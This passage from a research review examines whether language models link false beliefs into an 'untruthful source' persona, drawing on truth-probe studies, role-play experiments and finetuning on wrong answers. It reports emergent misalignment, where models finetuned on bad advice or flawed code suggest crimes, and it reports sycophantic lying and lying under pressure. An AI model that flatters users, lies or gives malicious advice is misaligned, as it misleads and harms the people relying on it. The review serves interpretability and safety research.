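Apart from the controls, every question in the study was about conspiracies or closely related suspicions. The study didn't test whether the imagined believer also gets chemistry or arithmetic wrong, so the high scores could reflect either one variable for all untruthful sources or a separate one for conspiracy writing.

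### One belief and a wider range of subjects

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) covered many more subjects. It used a survey in which 564 US residents rated 64 statements about history, science, health, religion, the supernatural, economics and politics. A factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups. For each respondent, the researchers gave a model the person's demographic details and their answer to one statement, and asked it to predict their other answers. For example, a model told that someone believes in talking to the dead became more likely to predict that they also believe souls can leave the body.

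The table gives the average distance between the predicted and the real answers on a six-point scale, so lower is better.

| Model | Demographics only | Plus one belief from the same group | Plus one belief from another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

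A belief from the same group improved every model's predictions, while one from another group made little difference or made them worse. The models could have improved by repeating the answer in the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers stated each belief both as agreement with a claim and as disagreement with its opposite, and most of the improvement remained.

These figures measure how closely a model's predictions match real people's beliefs, not how many errors it expects of them. If a model assumed that people who believe in ghosts are also wrong about taxes, and they aren't, its error would go up. This may have happened with Llama, although the irrelevant belief could also have simply disrupted its predictions. The factor analysis also looked for groups of beliefs that were as unrelated as possible, so a belief from one group could do little to improve predictions about another.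 The study shows that three of the four models mostly did not assume links that are weak or absent in people. All four models are small or old by current standards.

ChatGPT's results suggest that some neighbouring subjects are connected. A belief from another group reduced its error for statements about ghosts from 2.58 to 2.26, and for statements about psychic powers from 2.28 to 1.86. In the other seven groups the error rose slightly. Ghosts and psychic powers are closely related subjects, so a belief about one probably helped predict beliefs about the other. Conspiracy theories were less closely connected than the questionnaire study might suggest. One belief about a conspiracy theory reduced ChatGPT's error on the others only from 1.51 to 1.40. But Corso and his co-authors gave their models lists of up to 47 beliefs, which is much stronger evidence about a person than a single answer.

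### Does the model also get unrelated facts wrong?

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested unrelated facts directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in the questionnaire study, a ready-made conversation as if it had already taken part in it. In the conversation, an AI assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions about chakras, the model's own identity (such as whether it is a large language model) and basic science. In a separate test, the user announced "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, with two examples in the prompt.

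| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation | Correct on "opposite day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | not reported |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Basic science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 11.8% |

After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong and did noticeably worse on its own identity, a related subject for a character who claims to be a god. It still got nearly all of the science questions right. The small drop in science accuracy may be unrelated to chakras, because a conversation about whether the model was conscious also left science accuracy at 95.0%. If the model had inferred a source that is wrong about everything, science accuracy should have fallen much further.

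However, even people with unusual beliefs rarely get basic science wrong, so questions about tax or nutrition would be more informative.

The "opposite day" result shows that the model can give wrong answers on almost any subject when prompted to. The chakras conversation didn't trigger this behaviour. The experiment can't show whether false examples alone would trigger it, because the "opposite day" prompt combined them with an explicit instruction.

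Earlier experiments used false examples without such an instruction. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that wrong labels in a prompt's examples often did little harm, although GPT-J's performance on classification tasks fell by nearly 10%. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), each category always got the same wrong label. These labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy, and for most datasets the drop tended to grow as the number of examples rose towards 40. In both papers the test questions came from the same task as the examples, so a model could have learned the wrong labels as a rule of the task without inferring anything about the reliability of whoever wrote them.

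### Is the model only playing a part?

The prompts in these experiments tell a model to play a part, and the model obeys. The experiments can still test whether the model associates one false belief with others. The questionnaire prompts listed a respondent's beliefs about secret groups but not their views on UFOs, so the model had to supply those from what it had learned about such people. The role-playing is a stronger objection to the claim that the model itself comes to believe the falsehoods.

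Most of the evidence is against the claim that one false belief leads a model to predict others, at least for short prompts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false facts in the instructions of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They also translated the model's internal activations into words, and "false," "incorrect" and similar words came up much more often than when the prompt contained no facts.

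In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through a luminiferous aether but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

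Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it changed the internal reading of truth very little. Even finetuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the finetuned model asserted one of these beliefs and was then told that many experts disagreed, it defended the belief only 14% of the time. Prompted models did so even less often. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin withdraws the claim about the aether, explaining in character that Darwin is not a physicist.

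When a falsehood was one that its character would have rejected, the finetuned model defended it just 0.5% of the time. Learning what a particular person would believe didn't make it defend falsehoods in general. But historical figures are a weak test of general unreliability, because most of their errors are outdated facts. Darwin, for example, was hardly less reliable than other people in 1882.

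Emergently misaligned models showed larger internal shifts. In a finetuned, misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B, scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. The model defended its false claims 56% of the time. These statements differ from the ones about aether, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Scores for false statements on neutral subjects hardly changed, which suggests that this shift, too, didn't extend to falsehoods in general. A more intensive kind of character training raised scores by an intermediate 0.12, although those models defended their characters' beliefs 62% of the time.

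von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used characters who are wrong about present-day facts, including a flat-earther and a conspiracy theorist. They found that many existing probes failed on these characters' answers, partly because the probes detected whether an answer complied with the prompt. They trained a new probe on data that included true answers that broke an instruction and false ones that obeyed it. In Llama 3.3 70B, this probe distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.976, even when both appeared under the same character's prompt. A model that denies the Moon landings in character therefore still has information inside it that the denial is false.

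Longer conversations may have a deeper effect. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, yet after the chakras conversation it scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues worked well on the same model, Gemma 3 27B, but they tested it only on single questions that the model reliably answers correctly when it isn't playing a role. In another long conversation, two AI characters argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's reading switched with the speaker. This looks more like the model following the current speaker's view than being persuaded. In the chakras conversation, the reading for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, so the reversal was limited to the topic under discussion.

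## Probes: is there one internal signal for truth and falsehood?

Researchers who use truth probes to study role-play assume that a probe trained on one set of statements also works on others. This would be true for any subject if the model had a single internal signal for falsehood, but if it had a different signal for each subject, a probe trained on geography would not work on medicine.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

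Suppose researchers train a truth probe on true and false statements about which country a city is in. If the probe works on new statements about cities, it may have picked up something specific to cities. To test this, researchers apply the probe, without retraining it, to statements on another subject, such as translations from Spanish. If the probe still works, the two subjects must share whatever it detects.

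Marks and Tegmark reported successes of this kind in 2023. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked some of them against a classifier that saw only the wording of the statements and had no access to a language model. After training on comparisons between numbers, this classifier correctly classified 49% of the Spanish translations, which is chance. The published probes, for Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, correctly classified 97%. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The wording classifier got all of the "smaller than" statements wrong, presumably because the bigger number comes first in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements.

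Other researchers disputed that the signal was general. According to Ying and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes often failed to transfer between tasks. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones because they mix two directions, one that separates true from false in any sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not".

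### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues proposed their mixed structure, with general and specific signals side by side, to reconcile these findings. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
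| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong |

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered multiple-choice science questions on its own. It then saw each question again with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and named a preferred answer. The researchers counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user, which happened 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lying, they instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements broke this instruction, so the researchers counted them as the lies.

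Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception, but scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on all the data worked on both.

The inverted data make these scores harder to interpret. A probe that detected only literal truth would score 0 on these data, because the labels are reversed, and a probe that detected only whether a statement followed the prompt would score 1. The probe trained on everything has to rate an ordinary true statement as honest and a true statement from the "dishonest person" as a lie, so it can't be detecting falsehood alone. It may detect something closer to whether an answer is the one expected in that situation.

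Part of the separation between lying and other falsehoods seems to arise after pretraining. In the pretrained-only versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the finished chat models, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The signal may therefore be more unified just after pretraining than in the finished models, although 0.74 is still far from reliable.

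### Measuring how similar two probes are

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This treats all dimensions alike. In the data from Ying and colleagues, the activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100 of them. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary more. For probes with weights w_A and w_B it is

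(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each pair of activations varies together.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the dimension where their weights differ hardly varies.

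Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between probes accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, measured by AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although its ordinary cosine with a probe trained on empirical facts was close to zero. Low ordinary cosines are therefore poor evidence that a model has several unrelated signals for truth.

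The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Its numerator is the covariance of the scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If a probe trained on the test subject ranks its statements almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. We can use this to predict when probes transfer, but it doesn't explain why the model arranges its activations that way.

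### What transfer can and can't show

A general signal can exist even when transfer fails completely. Suppose that a model produces two internal readings for each statement, both with random noise of standard deviation 1. The first reading is general, and is 2 points higher for true statements on every subject. The second is 4 points higher for true statements about cities but 1 point lower for true statements about medicine. A probe trained on cities will weight the readings by how useful they are there, in the ratio 2 to 4. On medicine, the difference between its average scores for true and false statements is then

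2 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 0,

which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the general reading alone would score 0.92 on both subjects. The probe failed because a local signal drowned out the general one.

A probe can succeed after joint training on several subjects even if the model has no general truth signal. Suppose a model has two internal readings. One is 3 points higher for true statements about cities but is only noise for statements about medicine, and the other does the reverse. A probe that adds the two readings would score 0.93 on both subjects, although each reading tracks truth in only one. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may similarly be superpositions of specific ones.

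Testing a jointly trained probe on a new subject would help to tell these cases apart, since a sum of local signals should fail there. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on datasets of questions and claims. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, averaged 0.66 for Qwen2-7B and 0.39 for Mistral-7B on three other datasets. When probes were trained on three datasets and tested on one left out of training, the averages rose to 0.91 and 0.81. This is better evidence of a shared signal than success on subjects that were all in the training data.

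Joint training barely helped in three small GPT-2 models, where average scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. Cho and colleagues excluded a fifth dataset from the averages because its format was so different. Probes trained on misconceptions scored below chance on it, between 0.18 and 0.47, though a probe trained on the dataset itself scored 0.99. The other datasets all test fairly ordinary knowledge, so a signal shared among them may not extend to partisan distortion or medical fraud.

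### Removing directions one at a time

To look for general and specific signals directly, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations one by one. They trained a probe on all the subjects together, deleted its direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, and trained another probe on what remained. If h is the list of activations and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

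h′ = h − (h · v)v.

They repeated this until they had removed five general directions, then removed directions that only some of the subjects shared. Finally, they trained probes on each subject separately. These probes still worked well on their own subject but performed close to chance on the others.

The first general direction alone sorted between 85% and 100% of cases correctly, depending on the subject. In a separate analysis, the researchers erased the information about one kind of truth and checked whether other probes still transferred between subjects. Transfer was unaffected for some pairs of subjects and failed completely for others. They estimated that directions shared by three to six subjects carried more information than fully general or fully specific ones. This looks more like overlapping families of directions than a single variable or a set of unrelated ones.

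Some of the specific directions may not concern truth, though. A language model wrote most of the statements, and how it made true statements false could have left different traces in each subject. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which a wording-only classifier like Garg's would help measure.

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers can check for this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while a model works and seeing whether its answers change. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one subject raised the ratio of the two by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about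 7%.

Both effects were small, and steering did almost nothing when the model initially favored the wrong answer. When the model already strongly favored the right answer, specific directions strengthened that preference by making the wrong answer less likely. The researchers suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test was purely factual. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. Models may still use a general signal in other situations, but so far there is better evidence that they use the specific ones.

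### Layers, tasks and instructions

Whether a truth direction looks general also depends on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain sentences about cities were almost perfect on that kind of sentence but scored close to 0 on the negated versions, so they reversed true and false. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers did well on both.

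This is another possible explanation for the two directions that Bürger and colleagues found. At layer 7, the direction that reverses when "not" is added to a sentence accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier study had examined a layer where the model was only halfway through computing whether the sentence was true.

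At layer 25, a probe trained on single-step arithmetic, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Statements about arithmetic and geography have little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is good evidence of a shared signal for easy statements.

Some probes did poorly on harder statements. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. On arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59 under one of the prompts. The model may not have computed the answer, in which case there was no internal signal of truth for a probe to detect. Claims about tax or law often combine several facts, so a probe trained on simple statements could miss errors in them for this reason alone.

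Instructions also mattered. Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it. The comparison used the ordinary cosine, which may exaggerate the change, but probes trained without the question also did much worse at some layers when tested with it. The question improved other transfers. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic had transferred only weakly to the simple statements about cities, but scored 0.96 on them when the question was added.

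### False statements and unreliable sources

All of these probes concern whether a statement is false. The persona hypothesis requires a model to represent whether a source is unreliable, which is a different thing, although the two often coincide:

| Text | Is the statement false? | Is the source unreliable? |
|---|---|---|
| A health agency states that vaccines contain no microchips | No | No |
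| An encyclopedia misprints the date of a battle | Yes | No |
| A conspiracy site names the capital of France correctly | No | Yes |
| A conspiracy site states that vaccines contain microchips | Yes | Yes |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish the signals. Most datasets for truth probes lack such cases because they contain only isolated statements with no source. A truth direction can form without unreliable sources, since one appeared in a small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained only on true documents.

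The same researchers tested how the two signals might be connected in a large model, Llama 3 8B. They put false sentences about which languages people speak before another sentence on the same topic. After two false sentences, the probability of the right answer was about four and a half times lower than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations tended to raise that probability. How the model represents earlier statements therefore seems to influence what it predicts next, as a source variable would. But every sentence was about languages, so the model may have inferred only that the text is wrong about languages.

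Joshi and colleagues came closer to probing for a source. They gave Alpaca, an early chat model, questions from TruthfulQA and trained a probe to predict whether its answer would be truthful, using only activations from the question. The model had not yet started its answer, so the probe couldn't be detecting a false statement there. The probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Within the question, the score was highest at the end, and probing the finished answer raised it only slightly.

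A score of 65% is modest. In a related test on the same benchmark, about 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful. At that rate, always predicting "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time and give a weighted F1 of 46%. The probe's accuracy was at most about 70%. The questions also contain obvious clues. For example, someone who asks why the COVID vaccine is so deadly has assumed something false. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably detects such assumptions or the question's style. It might also detect that a question is hard. A model could represent any of these features without a variable for untruthful sources.

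The probe beat random guessing on five of the six largest topics, so it wasn't relying on the topic alone. Its uneven performance led Joshi and colleagues to suggest that truthful sources may form much smaller clusters. This is weak evidence for such clusters, because F1 also depends on how often the model is right about each topic. If 90% of the answers on a topic were untruthful, always predicting "untruthful" would give a weighted F1 of 85%. The questions on some topics may also contain clearer clues.

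A probe meant to identify the source of a text may be detecting only its wording. Garg re-examined a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which probes on a Llama 2 chat model identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored between 92% and 98%. As Garg notes, this doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its users. Wording is also a legitimate clue under the persona hypothesis, since a model has to infer the source from something. But a probe that recognised conspiracy sites by their vocabulary wouldn't show that the model groups them with careless financial advisers. To show that, the probe would have to work on unreliable sources with a different subject and style, and on pages where those sources are right.

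Tests of behaviour give little reason to expect a strong signal of this kind. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at judging which sources are reliable, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity. It also describes work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but this preference reversed when a claim from a less credible source was repeated several times. Models may still represent reliability internally without using it in these tasks, but no probe has yet shown such a representation across unrelated subjects.

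### Probing models finetuned on wrong answers

Researchers can try to create an untruthful source in a model's activations instead of searching for one. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) finetuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes distinguished the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Before finetuning, the models' best scores were between about 0.72 and 0.84.

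The probes also worked on exam questions about subjects such as biology, history and philosophy, scoring 0.91 for the smallest model and above 0.99 for the others. Finetuning on misconceptions initially appeared to have created a general signal for dishonesty.

A control experiment undermines that interpretation. Zolfaghari finetuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could also distinguish these copies, with scores of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Finetuning apparently leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever its content, and a probe could use that trace to identify the copy. Success on the exam questions doesn't rule this out, because the trace would be present there too.

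Zolfaghari found that the fingerprint direction had an average cosine of less than 0.05 with the honesty direction, and argues that the two are largely separate. But each pair of finetuned copies may have its own fingerprint, so the direction that separates the two control copies could differ from the one that separates the honest copy from the dishonest one even if both are only fingerprints. A stronger control would finetune many honest and many dishonest copies, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

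Two further tests were inconclusive. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Neither a fingerprint nor a concept of honesty easily explains this drop, since both should survive rewording. The original computing environment was lost, so the copies in this test may have had different finetuning settings. Steering along the honesty direction had small and inconsistent effects, and often made the models repeat themselves.

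Researchers can avoid the fingerprint by fitting a truth probe before finetuning and leaving it unchanged. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B and reports that finetuning did not degrade the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested their emergently misaligned models with probes fitted to the original models. The shifts were at least as large as those found with retrained probes, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of retraining.

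## Finetuning on narrow falsehoods: how far the change spreads

Finetuning changes a model's answers as well as its activations, and answers are easier to interpret. Joshi and colleagues ran an early test of whether such changes spread from one subject to another. They used Alpaca, the chat model they had also probed.

### Training on common misconceptions

One copy of Alpaca was finetuned on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and another on untruthful answers, and both were then tested on the remaining 164 questions. The questions are factually unrelated. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't help a model work out that a single day's weather isn't evidence about the climate. Any change in the answers to the test questions therefore has to come from something more general than the individual facts in the training answers.

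A second test used 83 questions about misconceptions from BigBench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Joshi and colleagues removed any that resembled questions in TruthfulQA. They also trained two control copies on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, whose questions don't have popular wrong answers.

| Finetuned on | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Truthful answers on BigBench misconceptions |
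|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 49.2% |

A grading model produced the TruthfulQA figures. Human graders were stricter but found the same pattern, with 32% truthful answers before finetuning, 58% after truthful finetuning and 7% after untruthful finetuning. On BigBench, the gain after truthful finetuning is about four questions, well within the margin of error of around 10 percentage points. The fall after untruthful finetuning is about 20 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

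Some of the fall may come from finetuning itself. We can split it into the change that a control copy also shows and the remainder. With TriviaQA as the control, the fall on TruthfulQA is

9.8 − 39.0 = (24.4 − 39.0) + (9.8 − 24.4) = −14.6 − 14.6.

Half of the 29.2-point drop on TruthfulQA also occurred in a model trained on true answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. With MS MARCO as the control, only 1.2 points would be shared. TriviaQA answers are mostly short, so the model trained on them may have learned to answer loaded questions briefly without correcting them. Other finetuning can also lower the score. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a case in which standard finetuning on one task lowered a small model's TruthfulQA accuracy by 13.9 points. A lower TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence of learned untruthfulness unless a control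 model keeps its score.

Joshi and colleagues also left whole groups of questions out of the truthful training, one at a time: 104 about misconceptions, 283 from specialised fields such as economics, law and nutrition, and 104 about subjects such as stereotypes, conspiracies and superstitions. Each time, truthfulness on the missing group improved almost as much as if the training had included it. Training on 20% of the questions also worked as well as training on 80%. The training seems to have brought out an existing tendency, since so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. But these tests used only truthful answers for training, so they don't show whether training on false answers about conspiracies would lead to false answers about nutrition.

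The improvement might also have little to do with truth. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. A model would therefore improve in every category if it learned to reject assumptions, and get worse if it learned to accept them. They added the second dataset to guard against such patterns, and the gain nearly disappeared there. The fall remained, but a model that learned to accept assumptions could do worse on any set of questions about misconceptions.

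All the test questions had popular wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model learned to be wrong or to repeat what many people believe. Testing on ordinary trivia questions could have separated the two, but Joshi and colleagues used those only for training.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports similar transfer in the truthful direction. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained to be more factual in one domain also became more factual in others, though training in the same domain worked better. Part of the improvement came with a loss of detail, and the models declined to answer more often. Even removing claims from the training texts at random made the models somewhat more factual.

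### From wrong answers to malicious ones

Most later work has studied emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a wider set, which is a better guide to how far the change spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

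Insecure code is flawed, but it isn't untruthful text in the usual sense. Turner and colleagues finetuned models on text that comes closer: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, and 99% of its answers were coherent, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Insecure code was less reliable at producing misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in two families of open models, Turner and colleagues saw it do so only in versions specialised for programming.

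Wang and colleagues at OpenAI covered the most subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily low dose of aspirin beforehand, which would thin the blood.

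Wrong answers in each of the eight domains caused a similar degree of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Correct answers didn't cause misalignment. GPT-4o trained on wrong car maintenance advice, for example, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The grading may explain some of that difference, because Wang and colleagues excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

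Mathematics is the most surprising of the eight domains, since a wrong solution normally harms nobody. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more likely to give evil answers. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) built on that result and found that the rate of misaligned answers depended on how wrong the solutions were.

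| Training data | Model | Measure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to eight selected questions | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to a wider set | 6% | Betley and colleagues |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | A model with 14 billion parameters | Misaligned answers | Up to 40% | Turner and colleagues |
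| Wrong answers in eight domains | GPT-4o | Malicious answers to 44 prompts | Similar in all eight, higher than for insecure code | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong solutions in mathematics | Qwen3.6 27B | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 4% for mild errors, over 60% for the worst | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different prompts and graders. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) allows a fairer comparison of three domains. It gave the same 168 prompts, all from outside the training domains, to three finetuned models, and sampled eight answers to each prompt:

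| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% |
| Financial advice | 34.5% |
| Sports advice | 27.3% |

Finance's lead over medicine may be partly chance, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The lead would be more than four standard errors if all 1,344 answers from each model were independent, but only about 1.5 if the eight answers to each prompt were always identical.

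The effect of bad financial advice also spread furthest in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which mixed the same three kinds of bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat. One model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, while the other five combinations of model and domain showed a negligible effect. Some tests may overstate how far the effect of financial advice spreads, because one of the eight usual questions is how to make a quick buck, and a reckless financial answer to it doesn't show a change on an unrelated subject. But that can't explain finance's lead on the 168 prompts, since none of them was about the training domain.

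The 18% result also shows that ordinary data can dilute the effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. Further training on just over a hundred examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the same model's misalignment to 0.5%, so the repair also spread between subjects.

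In most of these datasets, a language model wrote the wrong answers at researchers' request. Wang and colleagues also tried finetuning on errors that people had made naturally, including about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from real software. Models that stayed coherent gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time. However, the finetuned models could become incoherent within 5 to 10 training steps, so the coherent versions may have seen few of the errors. Still, when GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the human datasets, models trained on the new versions were more coherent and less misaligned. The effects of natural errors may therefore spread much less than those of deliberate ones, which matters for pretraining text, where natural errors are common.

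### Do the models also get more facts wrong?

The rates above measure how often models give harmful answers. Wang and colleagues, for example, define misalignment as malicious intent towards people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Under that definition, an accurate explanation of how to rob a bank would count as misaligned, but a wrong answer about the capital of Australia would not. High rates of misalignment therefore don't show that finetuning a model on false answers about cars makes it give false answers about tax.

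Wang and colleagues gave their models 179 prompts that tested for several kinds of bad behaviour, including factually incorrect answers. The mixture of bad behaviours varied with the training data. Models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The model trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, and was notably less likely than the others to give incorrect answers. Models trained on subtle errors recommended fewer illegal acts than models trained on obvious ones. If all these datasets had shifted the models along one line from truthful to untruthful, the mixtures should have been more alike.

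Wang and colleagues found that hallucination increased with any finetuning, harmless or harmful, so measurements of false statements also need a control. When they compared models trained on mixtures of secure and insecure code, they subtracted the scores of a model trained only on secure code.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on the code, mathematics and medical datasets from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, and measured its dishonesty. Each dataset has a correct version, a subtly flawed one and a severely flawed one. One of their tests, MASK, asks a model a question normally, then pressures it to answer differently. In one case, the model is told that an investigation found harmful substances in a product but has to reassure customers. A false answer under pressure is a lie if the model's first answer reflects what it believes.

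On MASK's questions about facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on flawed mathematics. For medicine it was 55.1 and 38.0. But on a part of the test about spreading disinformation, flawed mathematics had the opposite effect. A second benchmark, which looks for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its final answer, gave these rates of deception:

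| Subject of the training data | Correct | Subtly flawed | Severely flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

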